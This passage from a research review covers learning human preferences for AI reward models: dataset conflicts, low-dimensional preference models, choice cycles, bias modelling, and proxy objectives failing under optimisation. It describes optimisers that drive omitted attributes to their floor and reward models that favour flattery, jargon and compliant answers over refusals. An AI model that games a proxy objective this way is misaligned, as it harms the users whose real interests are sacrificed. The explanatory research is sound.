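| Flippant joke | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Reddit, LMArena | PRISM |
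| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

The datasets also conflict over safety. HH-RLHF's annotators tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's visitors usually chose the harmful answer over a correct refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the changed data scored 46% on a safety test, up from 9% with the original data; guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy on other tests hardly changed.

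These conflicts may come from differences in setting, so they don't show that the groups hold opposite values. Reddit users vote on comments written by people, while LMArena's visitors are often testing a chatbot's limits. A joke that works in a comment thread may be irritating in reply to a personal question. Each dataset may reflect a fairly simple rule for its own setting, as with the shopper who decides by price on a crowded web page and compares more carefully at home. Pooling the datasets then trains one reward model on both rules without indicating when each applies.

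The answers people choose between can also make them appear to have a preference they don't have. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Examples suggest that people reject these answers because the sustainability advice is irrelevant to the request. When someone asks for an elegant outfit for a formal event, for instance, one answer suggests a black tuxedo, and the other recommends renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. A reward model could learn from such comparisons to mark down sustainability in general, even when the question is about the environment.

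### The claim that 21 categories are enough

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, make the stronger claim that 21 categories capture more than 89% of preference variation across individuals. They began with 18,319 choices from an earlier release of the LMArena data. For each choice, they told the language model GPT-4o which answer the person had preferred and asked for the most likely reasons. This produced 4,469 different labels, such as "conciseness". GPT-4o then sorted the labels into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the choices.

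The 89% is therefore the share of machine-written labels that fall into the common categories, not the share of variance explained. It is hard to interpret because Vodrahalli and colleagues describe it as a share of the 4,469 different labels, but the category sizes they list add up to 2,752, or 62%. Perhaps they counted a label each time it occurred, which would give common labels more weight.

A set of categories can have high coverage and no predictive power. Suppose GPT-4o explained every choice by saying the winning answer was clearer. That one category would cover 100% of the choices, but it couldn't be used to predict the next one, because the explanation would fit whichever answer won. In the actual data, clarity applies to 48% of the choices, thoroughness to 39% and conciseness to 15%. Thoroughness and conciseness often favor opposite answers, so a list that contains both isn't enough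 to predict whether someone will choose the long answer or the short one.

Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the labels by showing 50 raters pairs of answers, telling them which answer most people preferred, and asking them to tick the reasons that applied. Raters ticked the reason written for that pair about 70% of the time, much more often than reasons taken from other pairs, and ticked "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time. This is good evidence that the explanations sound plausible to people who already know the result. Movva and colleagues' test is more demanding because their model has to predict unseen choices.

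The categories correspond to real properties of answers. Training a chatbot on the comparisons labelled as concise shortened its answers by about 60%, and training on a category's comparisons significantly improved nearly 40% of the results for that category. But Vodrahalli and colleagues never compared one person's choices with another's, so their figure doesn't measure how preferences vary between people. It also depends on the mix of topics. Humour hardly appears in choices about computer science but is much more common in those about the arts, so a dataset with fewer programming questions could have put different categories above the 1% threshold.

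### How people differ from each other

To study differences between people, researchers need several choices from each person and a model that lets their weights vary.

Bose and colleagues did this with LoRe, their low-rank model with shared scoring functions and separate weights for each user. They started from a reward model's embeddings of 4,096 numbers. They tried between 2 and 50 functions and chose the number that predicted best on validation data, but they report only the range, not the number chosen. The table shows the accuracy for people whose choices were not used to learn the functions.

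| Data | Choices from each new person | One score for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large, because four answers have only 16 possible patterns and so can place a person only roughly. On the summaries, the gain was just over two points with fifty answers from each person. The people who judged summaries may have agreed with each other more. Part of the PRISM gain may also come from better shared functions, which would help even if everyone had the same weights. But accuracy rose as new users supplied more examples, so individual weights account for at least some of the gain.

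Simple models have an advantage on small samples, so choosing the number of functions by predictive accuracy shows how many dimensions the data can support. People's tastes could vary along many more dimensions than four answers per person can reveal.

**Principal component analysis** can find the dimensions of preference without identifying individual raters. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 550,000 comparisons and subtracted the embedding of each rejected answer from that of the chosen one. The analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction can serve as a scoring function, and Luo and colleagues call the result a decomposed reward model.

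An embedding of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers gives that many directions, and the researchers used the first 100. To adapt to a new taste, they weighted each direction by how well it predicted a few example choices. They then tested the weighted sum on five qualities, including humour, scientific rigour and user-friendliness. With five examples for each quality, the weighted sum averaged 90% accuracy with a small reward model, compared with 71% for a single score, and 93% with a larger model, compared with 84%.

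Most of the first improvement, however, didn't require principal components. When Luo and colleagues adapted 100 random directions to the same examples, the small model reached 85%, so about 13 of the 19 percentage points came from reweighting many directions of any kind. Random directions helped less with the larger model, where accuracy was 82% or 88% depending on how the researchers drew the directions. Benchmark designers had also defined the qualities being tested, whereas a real person might want humour in one conversation and rigour in the next, or a combination of qualities that no benchmark covers.

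Principal components can also miscount preferences because they rank directions by how much answers differ, and people may care little about the largest differences or a great deal about small ones. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) provide evidence of this in *From Weights to Words*. They asked a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs, condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and located each dimension in the embeddings.

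For moral dilemmas, the ten named dimensions covered 15% of the variation between options, while the best ten principal components would cover about 26%, but the named dimensions predicted choices slightly better. For films, the named dimensions covered less than half as much variation as the best ten components and predicted choices about equally well. They also beat ten random directions by 8 percentage points on dilemmas and 7 on films. The two experiments had about 450 people each. Each person made only 20 choices, which again favours a small model.

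For chatbot answers, 15 dimensions such as conciseness, structure and emotional resonance cover 6% of the variation, compared with about 43% for the best 15 components. These dimensions could still capture most of what people care about, because coverage is a poor guide to prediction. But Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test them on people's choices between chatbot answers, so there is no evidence yet that they do.

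Another of their results suggests that asking people to confirm a short list may not make it more predictive. In one film condition, participants could remove statements about their tastes that they thought were wrong. They clearly preferred the resulting summary of their preferences to one based on their choices alone, but it predicted their choices no better.

Some recent work assumes that preferences are low-dimensional. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, for example, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) model each user's preferences as varying along a few dimensions within a larger space, and argue from this that training on pairs of conflicting preferences should generalise well. Their experiments test the training method and don't estimate the number of dimensions.

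Movva and colleagues come closest to measuring how much people differ on each feature. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so they could let a feature's effect vary between annotators and estimate its spread. Annotators disagreed most, by far, about layout. Writing in prose instead of lists had an average effect of −0.37 on the log odds of winning, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across people, which implies that about 18% of annotators prefer prose. The next-largest standard deviation was 0.22, for several features including sustainability, and the smallest was 0.07. Adjusting only for each person's taste in layout raised the AUC by about 1% after 16 conversations, a small but real gain.

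### Values on which chatbots hardly differ

Layout could be the most divisive feature because people care about it, or because ordinary chatbot answers give them little else to disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this by writing answers that differed in their values, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

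Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each: a model's default answer, a balanced answer, and two that leaned toward opposite ends of a dimension of values. Most of the requests concerned one of two dimensions that political scientists have found to account for much of the variation in values worldwide. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. A person's score was the average of their choices, with 1 for the secular or self-expressive answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional or survival-oriented one.

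In all five countries, scores clustered around the balanced position but spread into every combination of the two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 leading models and let them answer freely. In English, almost all the models' scores were both secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model scores.

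The spread among people is probably smaller than it looks. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven for each if they were equally common. Even if everyone chose at random among the three written answers, averages over seven choices would have a standard deviation of 0.15. A model's score averages over more requests, so chance spreads it less. But chance can't explain all the differences among people, because some vary between groups. In the Community Alignment data, Movva and colleagues found that the effect of spiritual reflections varied with people's politics, and the effect of traditional, authority-respecting advice varied by country.

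Models give similar answers, which limits the preferences a dataset can measure. The usual way to collect feedback is to draw several answers independently from one or more models. Sets of four answers drawn this way for the survey's requests included a traditional answer only 15% of the time, and one that favoured survival values 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues raised these figures to 60% and 53% by asking a single model to write four answers together that represent diverse values, although the instruction didn't mention either dimension.

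They also showed that a lack of variety among the answers can hide a very simple preference. They replaced the human annotators with GPT-4o and told it to choose whichever answer leaned further toward one value, such as tradition. When the answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, fine-tuning a chatbot on these choices barely changed its values, and the trained version won only about half of its comparisons with the original. With answers written to be diverse, it won about 70% to 90%. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons. It made mistakes on 14% to 22% of hand-labelled examples, but it was the judge for both methods.

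Zhang and colleagues used this way of writing answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. The more varied answers changed which factors mattered without making the choices much harder to summarise. They brought out preferences about content that PRISM could hardly measure, including the dislike of irrelevant environmental advice. Yet 32 features captured 70% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, close to PRISM's 77%, and layout remained the most divisive feature. The answers varied mainly in values, though, and all came from one model. The test doesn't cover long tasks, unfamiliar subjects or answers that a future model might write.

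### Better features can break a single score

More varied answers take more features to describe. Recording those features lets a model represent differences it had missed. It can also expose a different kind of complexity, because some of the newly represented comparisons may not be rationalizable, meaning that no single ranking of the options could have produced them.

Suppose a chatbot gives one of three answers to a medical question. One is brief, one is detailed, and one is cautious and advises seeing a doctor. Annotators fall into three equal groups:

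| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Detailed | Brief | Cautious |
| B | Brief | Cautious | Detailed |
| C | Cautious | Detailed | Brief |

Two-thirds of annotators prefer the detailed response to the brief one, two-thirds prefer the brief one to the cautious one, and two-thirds prefer the cautious one to the detailed one. This is the same kind of cycle as in the academic adviser's choices of meeting place.

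Now suppose the only recorded feature is whether an answer is detailed, and that all three pairs are equally common. The brief and cautious answers then look identical. The detailed answer beats one of them two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons overall. A single score that rates all answers equally fits these data perfectly, and people would seem to have no preference. Adding a feature for caution separates the three answers and reveals the cycle.

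| Recorded features | Accuracy of the best prediction for each pair | Accuracy of the best single ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 50% | 50% |
| Detailed and cautious | 67% | 56% |

The extra feature improves both predictions, but it also creates an 11-percentage-point gap that no single score can close. Such a gap can't occur with one yes/no feature, because there are only two kinds of answer to compare. Five yes/no features distinguish 32 kinds of answer, which form 496 pairs and 4,960 sets of three, and any of those sets could contain a cycle. This is the tradeoff between representation and rationalizability. So a score's good fit with crude features is weak evidence that people's preferences are consistent.

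The reward model that Movva and colleagues use as a benchmark gives each answer one score, so it can't represent a cycle either. Its AUC of 0.766 is an estimate of what a single score can achieve, and a model that compared the two answers directly might do better. How much better depends on how common cycles are in real feedback, which these figures don't measure.

Annotator features can have the opposite effect from answer features. In the medical example, recording each annotator's group removes the cycle, just as knowing the adviser's classroom does. Low-rank models can use this structure if they have enough choices from each person to tell the groups apart. They can't represent a cycle within one person's preferences, because they still give each answer a single score for each person.

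## Whether a simple choice rule shows a simple preference

A model with a few factors can predict someone's choices well without showing what the person wants. For example, a phone buyer who never looks at how many years of security updates a phone will get may still care about updates, because people might not look at everything they care about.

### Four reasons to ignore an attribute

Suppose a shop shows a customer twelve pairs of phones, with equal prices within each pair. In each pair, the brand P phone gets five years of updates and the brand Q phone gets four. The shop lists the years of updates only on a separate page. She never opens that page, and she picks brand P every time.

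She may care a little about updates but know that the gap is always too small to outweigh the brand. She may care only about updates and know that brand P supports its phones for longer, so she can choose by brand alone. She may care a lot about updates, but not enough to open two pages for every pair. Or she may not care about updates at all. An observer who starts out thinking these four explanations equally likely will still think so after seeing twelve of these choices, or any larger number of them.

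New choices can distinguish between the explanations. For each one, the table lists a set of part-worths and what the buyer would choose if the shop printed the years of updates next to the price.

| Why she ignored updates | Part-worth of brand P | Part-worth of one more year | Equal updates | Q has one more year | Q has six more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap was too small | 2 | 0.5 | P | P | Q |
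| The brand already told her | 0 | 1 | Either | Q | Q |
| Checking took too much effort | 2 | 3 | P | Q | Q |
| Updates don't matter to her | 2 | 0 | P | P | P |

A conjoint study rules out the second explanation by varying attributes independently, but respondents may still ignore an attribute (attribute non-attendance) because the options differ little on it or because considering it takes effort. Interpreting the new choices also requires assuming that printing the number changes only what she knows. If people construct their preferences as they answer, seeing the number could make updates seem important.

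### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

These tests also assume that once the buyer has the facts, she tries to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that her behaviour can't establish this. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. They assume the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, which is more than any experiment could reveal. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that behaviour.

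Suppose the buyer picks P when the shop hides the years of updates and Q when it prints them. All five explanations predict both choices.

| What she wants | How she turns it into choices |
|---|---|
| Long updates and, less strongly, brand P | Picks the best phone she can without opening extra pages |
| Short updates and, less strongly, brand Q | Picks the worst phone she can without opening extra pages |
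| Nothing | Picks P when the years are hidden and Q when they are printed, whatever she wants |
| P when the years are hidden, Q when they are printed | Always picks what she wants most |
| Q when the years are hidden, P when they are printed | Always picks what she wants least |

A learner that prefers simple explanations may not choose the first, which is the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation must generate her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The last three consist of little more than that program, so they are among the simplest. The second is the first with both signs reversed, so it is about as long.

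Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for any programming language that can express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, because it must specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation has to include that difference. The conjecture is plausible for a person's behavior as a whole, but less obviously so for one phone buyer's choices. But even if it is false, a learner can't use simplicity to tell whether the buyer likes long updates or hates them.

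The result shows that preferences can't be learned without assumptions, but modest ones may be enough. The learner can rule out the second and fifth explanations by assuming that she doesn't systematically choose what she likes least, and the third by assuming that she wants something. To rule out the fourth, the learner must also assume that what she wants in a phone doesn't depend on where the shop prints the number. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

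Looking inside the decision process can also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and think her cards are better, or she may want Bob to win and think, from his confident play, that his are better. If her reasoning were a readable program, an observer could check whether it used her cards or Bob's behaviour, but only if they knew what its variables stood for.

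### Known biases and learned biases

One practical response is to build in biases that psychologists have already documented. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person prefers to wait the extra day when both rewards are about a month away.

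In one of their examples, someone eats at a donut shop on two outings. On a third, the person takes a detour around a donut shop to a vegetarian café. A model without the bias infers a preference for donuts and treats the third outing as a random error. The model with the bias can explain the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation, and assigns a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. Of 50 people shown the same outings, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

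That is too close to an even split to confirm the model's answer, but it suggests that people don't simply count choices. Using human judgment as the standard also brings in the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

A learner that assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one that assumes no bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

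Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident and some made random errors. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the reward function each method inferred.

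| How the learner models planning | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator only |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, assumes optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Neural network, assumes optimal planning with random errors | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Neural network, learns from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Neural network, starts near optimal and then learns | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Neural network, learns with neither kind of help | 2.6% | 2.6% |
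| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal planning | 71.9% | 98.1% |

On average, learning the biases worked better than either fixed assumption. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network's imprecise planning reduces performance more than learning the biases improves it, because an exact planner reached 98.1% with an optimal demonstrator. But the exact planner reached only 9% with a demonstrator whose sole flaw was random error, so its advantage depends on knowing that the demonstrator is consistent.

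The fifth row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Without known rewards or a near-optimal starting point, the network inferred almost useless reward functions. Yet it was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do when the grid's walls moved. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. Accurate predictions, even in somewhat new conditions, are therefore weak evidence that a learner has found what someone wants.

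Biases can make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their path doesn't show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### When looking has a cost

Tan and colleagues suggest replacing the list of biases with a single assumption, resource rationality, that people make good use of limited time and computation. Suppose the buyer who finds checking too much effort thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Q offers one more year of updates, and that otherwise P is at least as good on updates. Finding the extra year would gain her 3 − 2 = 1, so checking is worth 0.1 on average. If the effort of opening the pages is equivalent to a loss of 0.2, she is right not to look. If she were ordering 50 identical phones for an office,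 checking would be worth 5 and she would look, but a buyer who doesn't care about updates still wouldn't.

Tan and colleagues say this assumption may avoid the problem that simplicity can't solve. The learner treats behaviour as an attempt to do well and gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. This excludes a buyer who always picks the worst phone, but only because the learner has assumed that people aren't like that. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that researchers can carry out the programme in practice. They also reject the idea that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which researchers would need to assume to explain biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced.

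Even for people who use their attention sensibly, a learner has to know how much attention they paid. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of choosing one answer over another as

log odds = default tendency + attention × difference in value

Suppose the annotator has no default tendency. If two answers differ in value by 4 but the annotator's attention is only 0.1, the log odds are 0.4 and the better answer wins 60% of the time. It also wins 60% of the time if their values differ by 0.4 and attention is 1. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as small differences in value. Xing proved that comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and default tendencies. A clearer display that raised attention to 1 would separate these two cases, because the better answer would then win 98% of the time in the first and still 60% in the second.

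Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time because the flaw in C is obvious beside B. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times in total and B wins 128, so the Bradley–Terry model scores B above A, although A wins both of its match-ups.

Xing also looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes between chatbots from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. So a single score per chatbot fits these votes well but not perfectly. The excess could come from uneven attention, but pooling different people and questions can also create cycles.

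Response times may supply some of the missing information. In an experiment with 25 people and 31,854 trials, people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times carried a little. People took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. The task had right answers, though, so the experiment doesn't show that response times can distinguish indifference from inattention when people judge chatbot answers.

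*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when a learner must intervene instead of just watching. It considers users who repeatedly choose among options that succeed or fail. If a user notices only 80% of successes, an option that works half the time seems to them to work 40% of the time. An unbiased user whose option really works 40% of the time would behave identically, so an observer who sees only choices cannot tell the two users apart.

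Users with confirmation bias, who dismiss the failures of an option they already trust, are easier to identify. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user abandons it and a biased one stays. In simulations, this separated the two types almost completely within 16 rounds when the observer also forced the user to keep choosing the option, and within 27 when the user chose freely. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row too disruptive for real users and say that fabricated outcomes should be prohibited. The test also can't identify the user who misses a fifth of all successes.

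People may also still be learning what works for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves guarantees for learning preferences in some such settings and impossibility results in others.

### What preferences leave out

Tan and colleagues raise a wider objection that would apply even if a learner modelled the decision process correctly. A preference shows which option someone thinks is better but not why, and the reason affects how they will judge new options. One buyer may want a phone with years of software updates for security, and another because she hates waste. They rank today's phones identically but could disagree about a rental plan that replaces a secure phone every year. Some values may also be impossible to measure on a common scale. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may prefer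 neither, yet not consider them equally good.

One proposal is to model decisions in three steps: people evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. Choices alone may reveal too little about the values, so the proposal also suggests using what language models learn from human text about concepts such as helpfulness. This is a research agenda, so it isn't yet clear how much the approach would improve predictions.

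Someone in Samuelson's tradition could reply that stable choices are the only evidence a learner can test. If two accounts of a buyer's values predict the same choices everywhere, no data can favour one over the other, and if they predict different responses to the rental plan, the learner can offer her the plan. Economists who study choices over time accept a similar limit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can separate rewards, beliefs and patience only by making assumptions that go beyond the choices. For example, a researcher can assume that a player serving in a game cares only about winning, and then estimate what the player believes about each serve.

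This view is right for forecasting under unchanged conditions. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to having two theories of gravity that always make the same predictions, so physicists could use either. But we also use preferences to decide how to act on someone's behalf. Suppose a shopping assistant can read every specification page without effort, and finds that P offers five years of updates and Q offers seven. Q is better for the buyer by 6 to 2 if she skipped those pages to save effort, but P is better by 2 to 0 if updates don't matter to her. Her past choices fit both cases. Asking her would help if the assistant can assume she answers honestly and knows her own tastes.

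## When a simple model that fits fails under new conditions

A shopping assistant that can search every phone on the market will find options unlike any the buyer has chosen between before. A model may fit almost all of someone's past choices and still recommend a phone they would never accept. Accuracy on familiar choices is a poor predictor of this risk, as it was of the effect of switching from Garmin to Magellan. Four mechanisms explain many of these failures, and they often occur together.

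### How a good fit breaks down

Sometimes an attribute never varied in the training data. If every phone in a sample works on the buyer's network, her choices can't show how much network compatibility matters to her. In the same way, choices between chatbot answers that express similar values can't show which values people prefer.

Two attributes may also vary together in training but not under new conditions. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found a clear case in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the right solution always put the final answer in a box, and the wrong one always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Accuracy would have fallen below 5% if the model had gone only by format, so it mostly judged the mathematics,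 but the swap still reversed its choice on more than a fifth of the questions.

Means and ends are often correlated in this way. Suppose someone saves for 50 days to take a holiday worth 100 to them, or about 2 per day of saving. If a learner assigns 5 to each day with full savings because the person is pleased to have them, the best plan under its model is to keep the money and never travel. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight reward for a means can produce severe misalignment of this kind.

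Third, a person may have a cut-off that the sampled options rarely reached. Suppose a buyer treats 10 extra grams as equivalent to a $4 higher price, but refuses any phone over 300 grams. If 1% of phones are that heavy, ten random pairs have only an 18% chance of including one. A model fitted to the lighter phones would predict that she'd choose a 400-gram phone over a 200-gram one for a $100 discount, since the extra weight would be equivalent to only $80.

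Finally, an optimiser looks for the options with the highest predicted utility. These are often extreme, and the model is more likely to overrate them than most other options. A small error that seldom affects a comparison between two random options can therefore affect almost every option the optimiser picks.

### The phone without a network

Suppose a buyer ranks phones by 2a + b, where a is battery life and b is camera quality, but rejects any phone that lacks c, the radio for her network. In the sample, 98% of phones have the radio, regardless of battery life or camera quality. In random pairs, both phones have it 96% of the time and exactly one has it 3.9% of the time. In half of the pairs where only one has it, the phone without it has the higher 2a + b. A model that ignores c is therefore wrong on about 2% of pairs. In 300 comparisons that is about six answers, which a researcher could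 easily take for careless mistakes.

Now an optimiser uses this model to design a phone with $200 of parts. Each $20 buys one point of battery life or camera quality, and the radio costs $40. With the radio, the best design spends the other $160 on the battery and scores 16. Without it, the best design spends all $200 on the battery and scores 20. So the optimiser leaves out the radio, and the buyer rejects every phone it designs.

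If the radio had cost nothing, dropping it wouldn't have raised the score, so the optimiser wouldn't have favoured phones without it. Cost also matters when the optimiser only selects from existing phones. Suppose phones without the radio score one standard deviation higher on average because their makers spent the savings elsewhere. The model is then wrong about 3% of random pairs. The table shows how the share of useless phones grows as the optimiser becomes more selective, assuming scores in each group follow a bell curve.

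| Minimum score, in standard deviations above the average phone with a radio | Phones that reach it | Share of these without the radio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 3% |
| 2 | 1 in 39 | 12% |
| 3 | 1 in 560 | 26% |
| 4 | 1 in 17,000 | 47% |
| 5 | 1 in 1.1 million | 69% |

A shopper who uses the model to choose from a few dozen phones will usually be happy with the choice, but a system that uses it to search millions will usually pick a phone that doesn't work.

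### Optimising an incomplete list of attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective, called a proxy, that includes only some of them. They assume that:

- the person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, and the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes
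- every attribute uses up shared resources, which limits the combinations that are possible
- each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor
- the machine keeps changing the world until the proxy gets as high as it can, or rises without limit.

If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes in the proxy. This may or may not be disastrous, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person down to that level or below it, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction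 makes it either impossible or worse than that level.

A small example shows what the conditions do. Suppose a phone's battery life x and toughness y both start at 0 and share a fixed budget, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The machine maximises x alone. In one version, the buyer's utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each further gain adds less and each further loss takes away more. In the other, it is x + y.

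| Floor for toughness | Final utility with −e^(−x) − e^(−y) | Final utility with x + y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.1 | 0 |
| −3 | −20 | 0 |
| −10 | −22,000 | 0 |

The first buyer started at −2 and can lose any amount if the floor is low enough. The second loses nothing, because longer battery life always makes up for lower toughness, however far the machine lowers it. Her utility function fails the compactness condition. Omitting an attribute is therefore most dangerous when it can become very bad and nothing else can make up for it, as with the missing radio.

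Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a recommendation system whose owner cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The owner's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system optimizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement, it raises both to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. A system that began with 3, 3, 6 and 6 would fall from 18 to 14.1. The loss is limited in this example because pushing diversity or well-being below zero frees no more resources.

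Neth objected in 2026 that the theorem covers only proxies that leave attributes out, whereas a proxy could include every attribute in a simplified form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues found in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) that such proxies can fail too. Suppose the model has the right attributes but reverses their weights, using a + 2b where the buyer uses 2a + b. If a and b are independent and follow the same bell curve, the two rules rank about 80% of random pairs the same way. But with ten points to divide between a and b, the model puts all ten into b, the camera, which gives the buyer a utility of 10 when she could have had 20.

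Cross and colleagues proved that the worst case depends on which options are efficient, where an option is efficient if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. When the range of options is bounded, some proxy that rises with every attribute will lead to the efficient option that people like least. In their example, a restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Including every attribute in the proxy guarantees that the result is efficient, but people may still dislike it.

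### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

A standard accuracy test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, so it may miss all four mechanisms. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes that researchers also test a learner on requirements it wasn't trained on. Several recent studies have run roughly similar tests on reward models by changing the prompts, the style of the answers or the people whose choices the models have to predict.

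Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of style separately, using 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to be longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers. Across the five features, four reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted with it more than half the time.

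These mistakes probably come partly from correlations in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because experts use technical terms in good answers. The rewritten answers contained the jargon without the expertise. On average, increasing the strength of the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with the reward models' preferences (+0.36). The models' preference for lists was a much smaller problem. People liked the lists too, so it conflicted with the human majority only about 15% of the time.

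The clearest evidence about shortcuts comes from *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, July 2026). The researchers used about 58,000 pairs of answers from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of users, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and absent five times. The more that training on a pair improved the model's prediction of the choice, the more the model had memorised that pair instead of learning a rule that covered it.

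The models predicted most choices well, even ones they hadn't trained on, which fits the evidence that a few factors explain most feedback. But on unseen pairs, they tended to favour longer answers and ones that complied with the request. When someone had preferred a refusal or a brief answer, sometimes a single word, the models often predicted the choice correctly only after training on that very pair. They had learned a simple rule and memorised the exceptions, without learning when people want a short answer.

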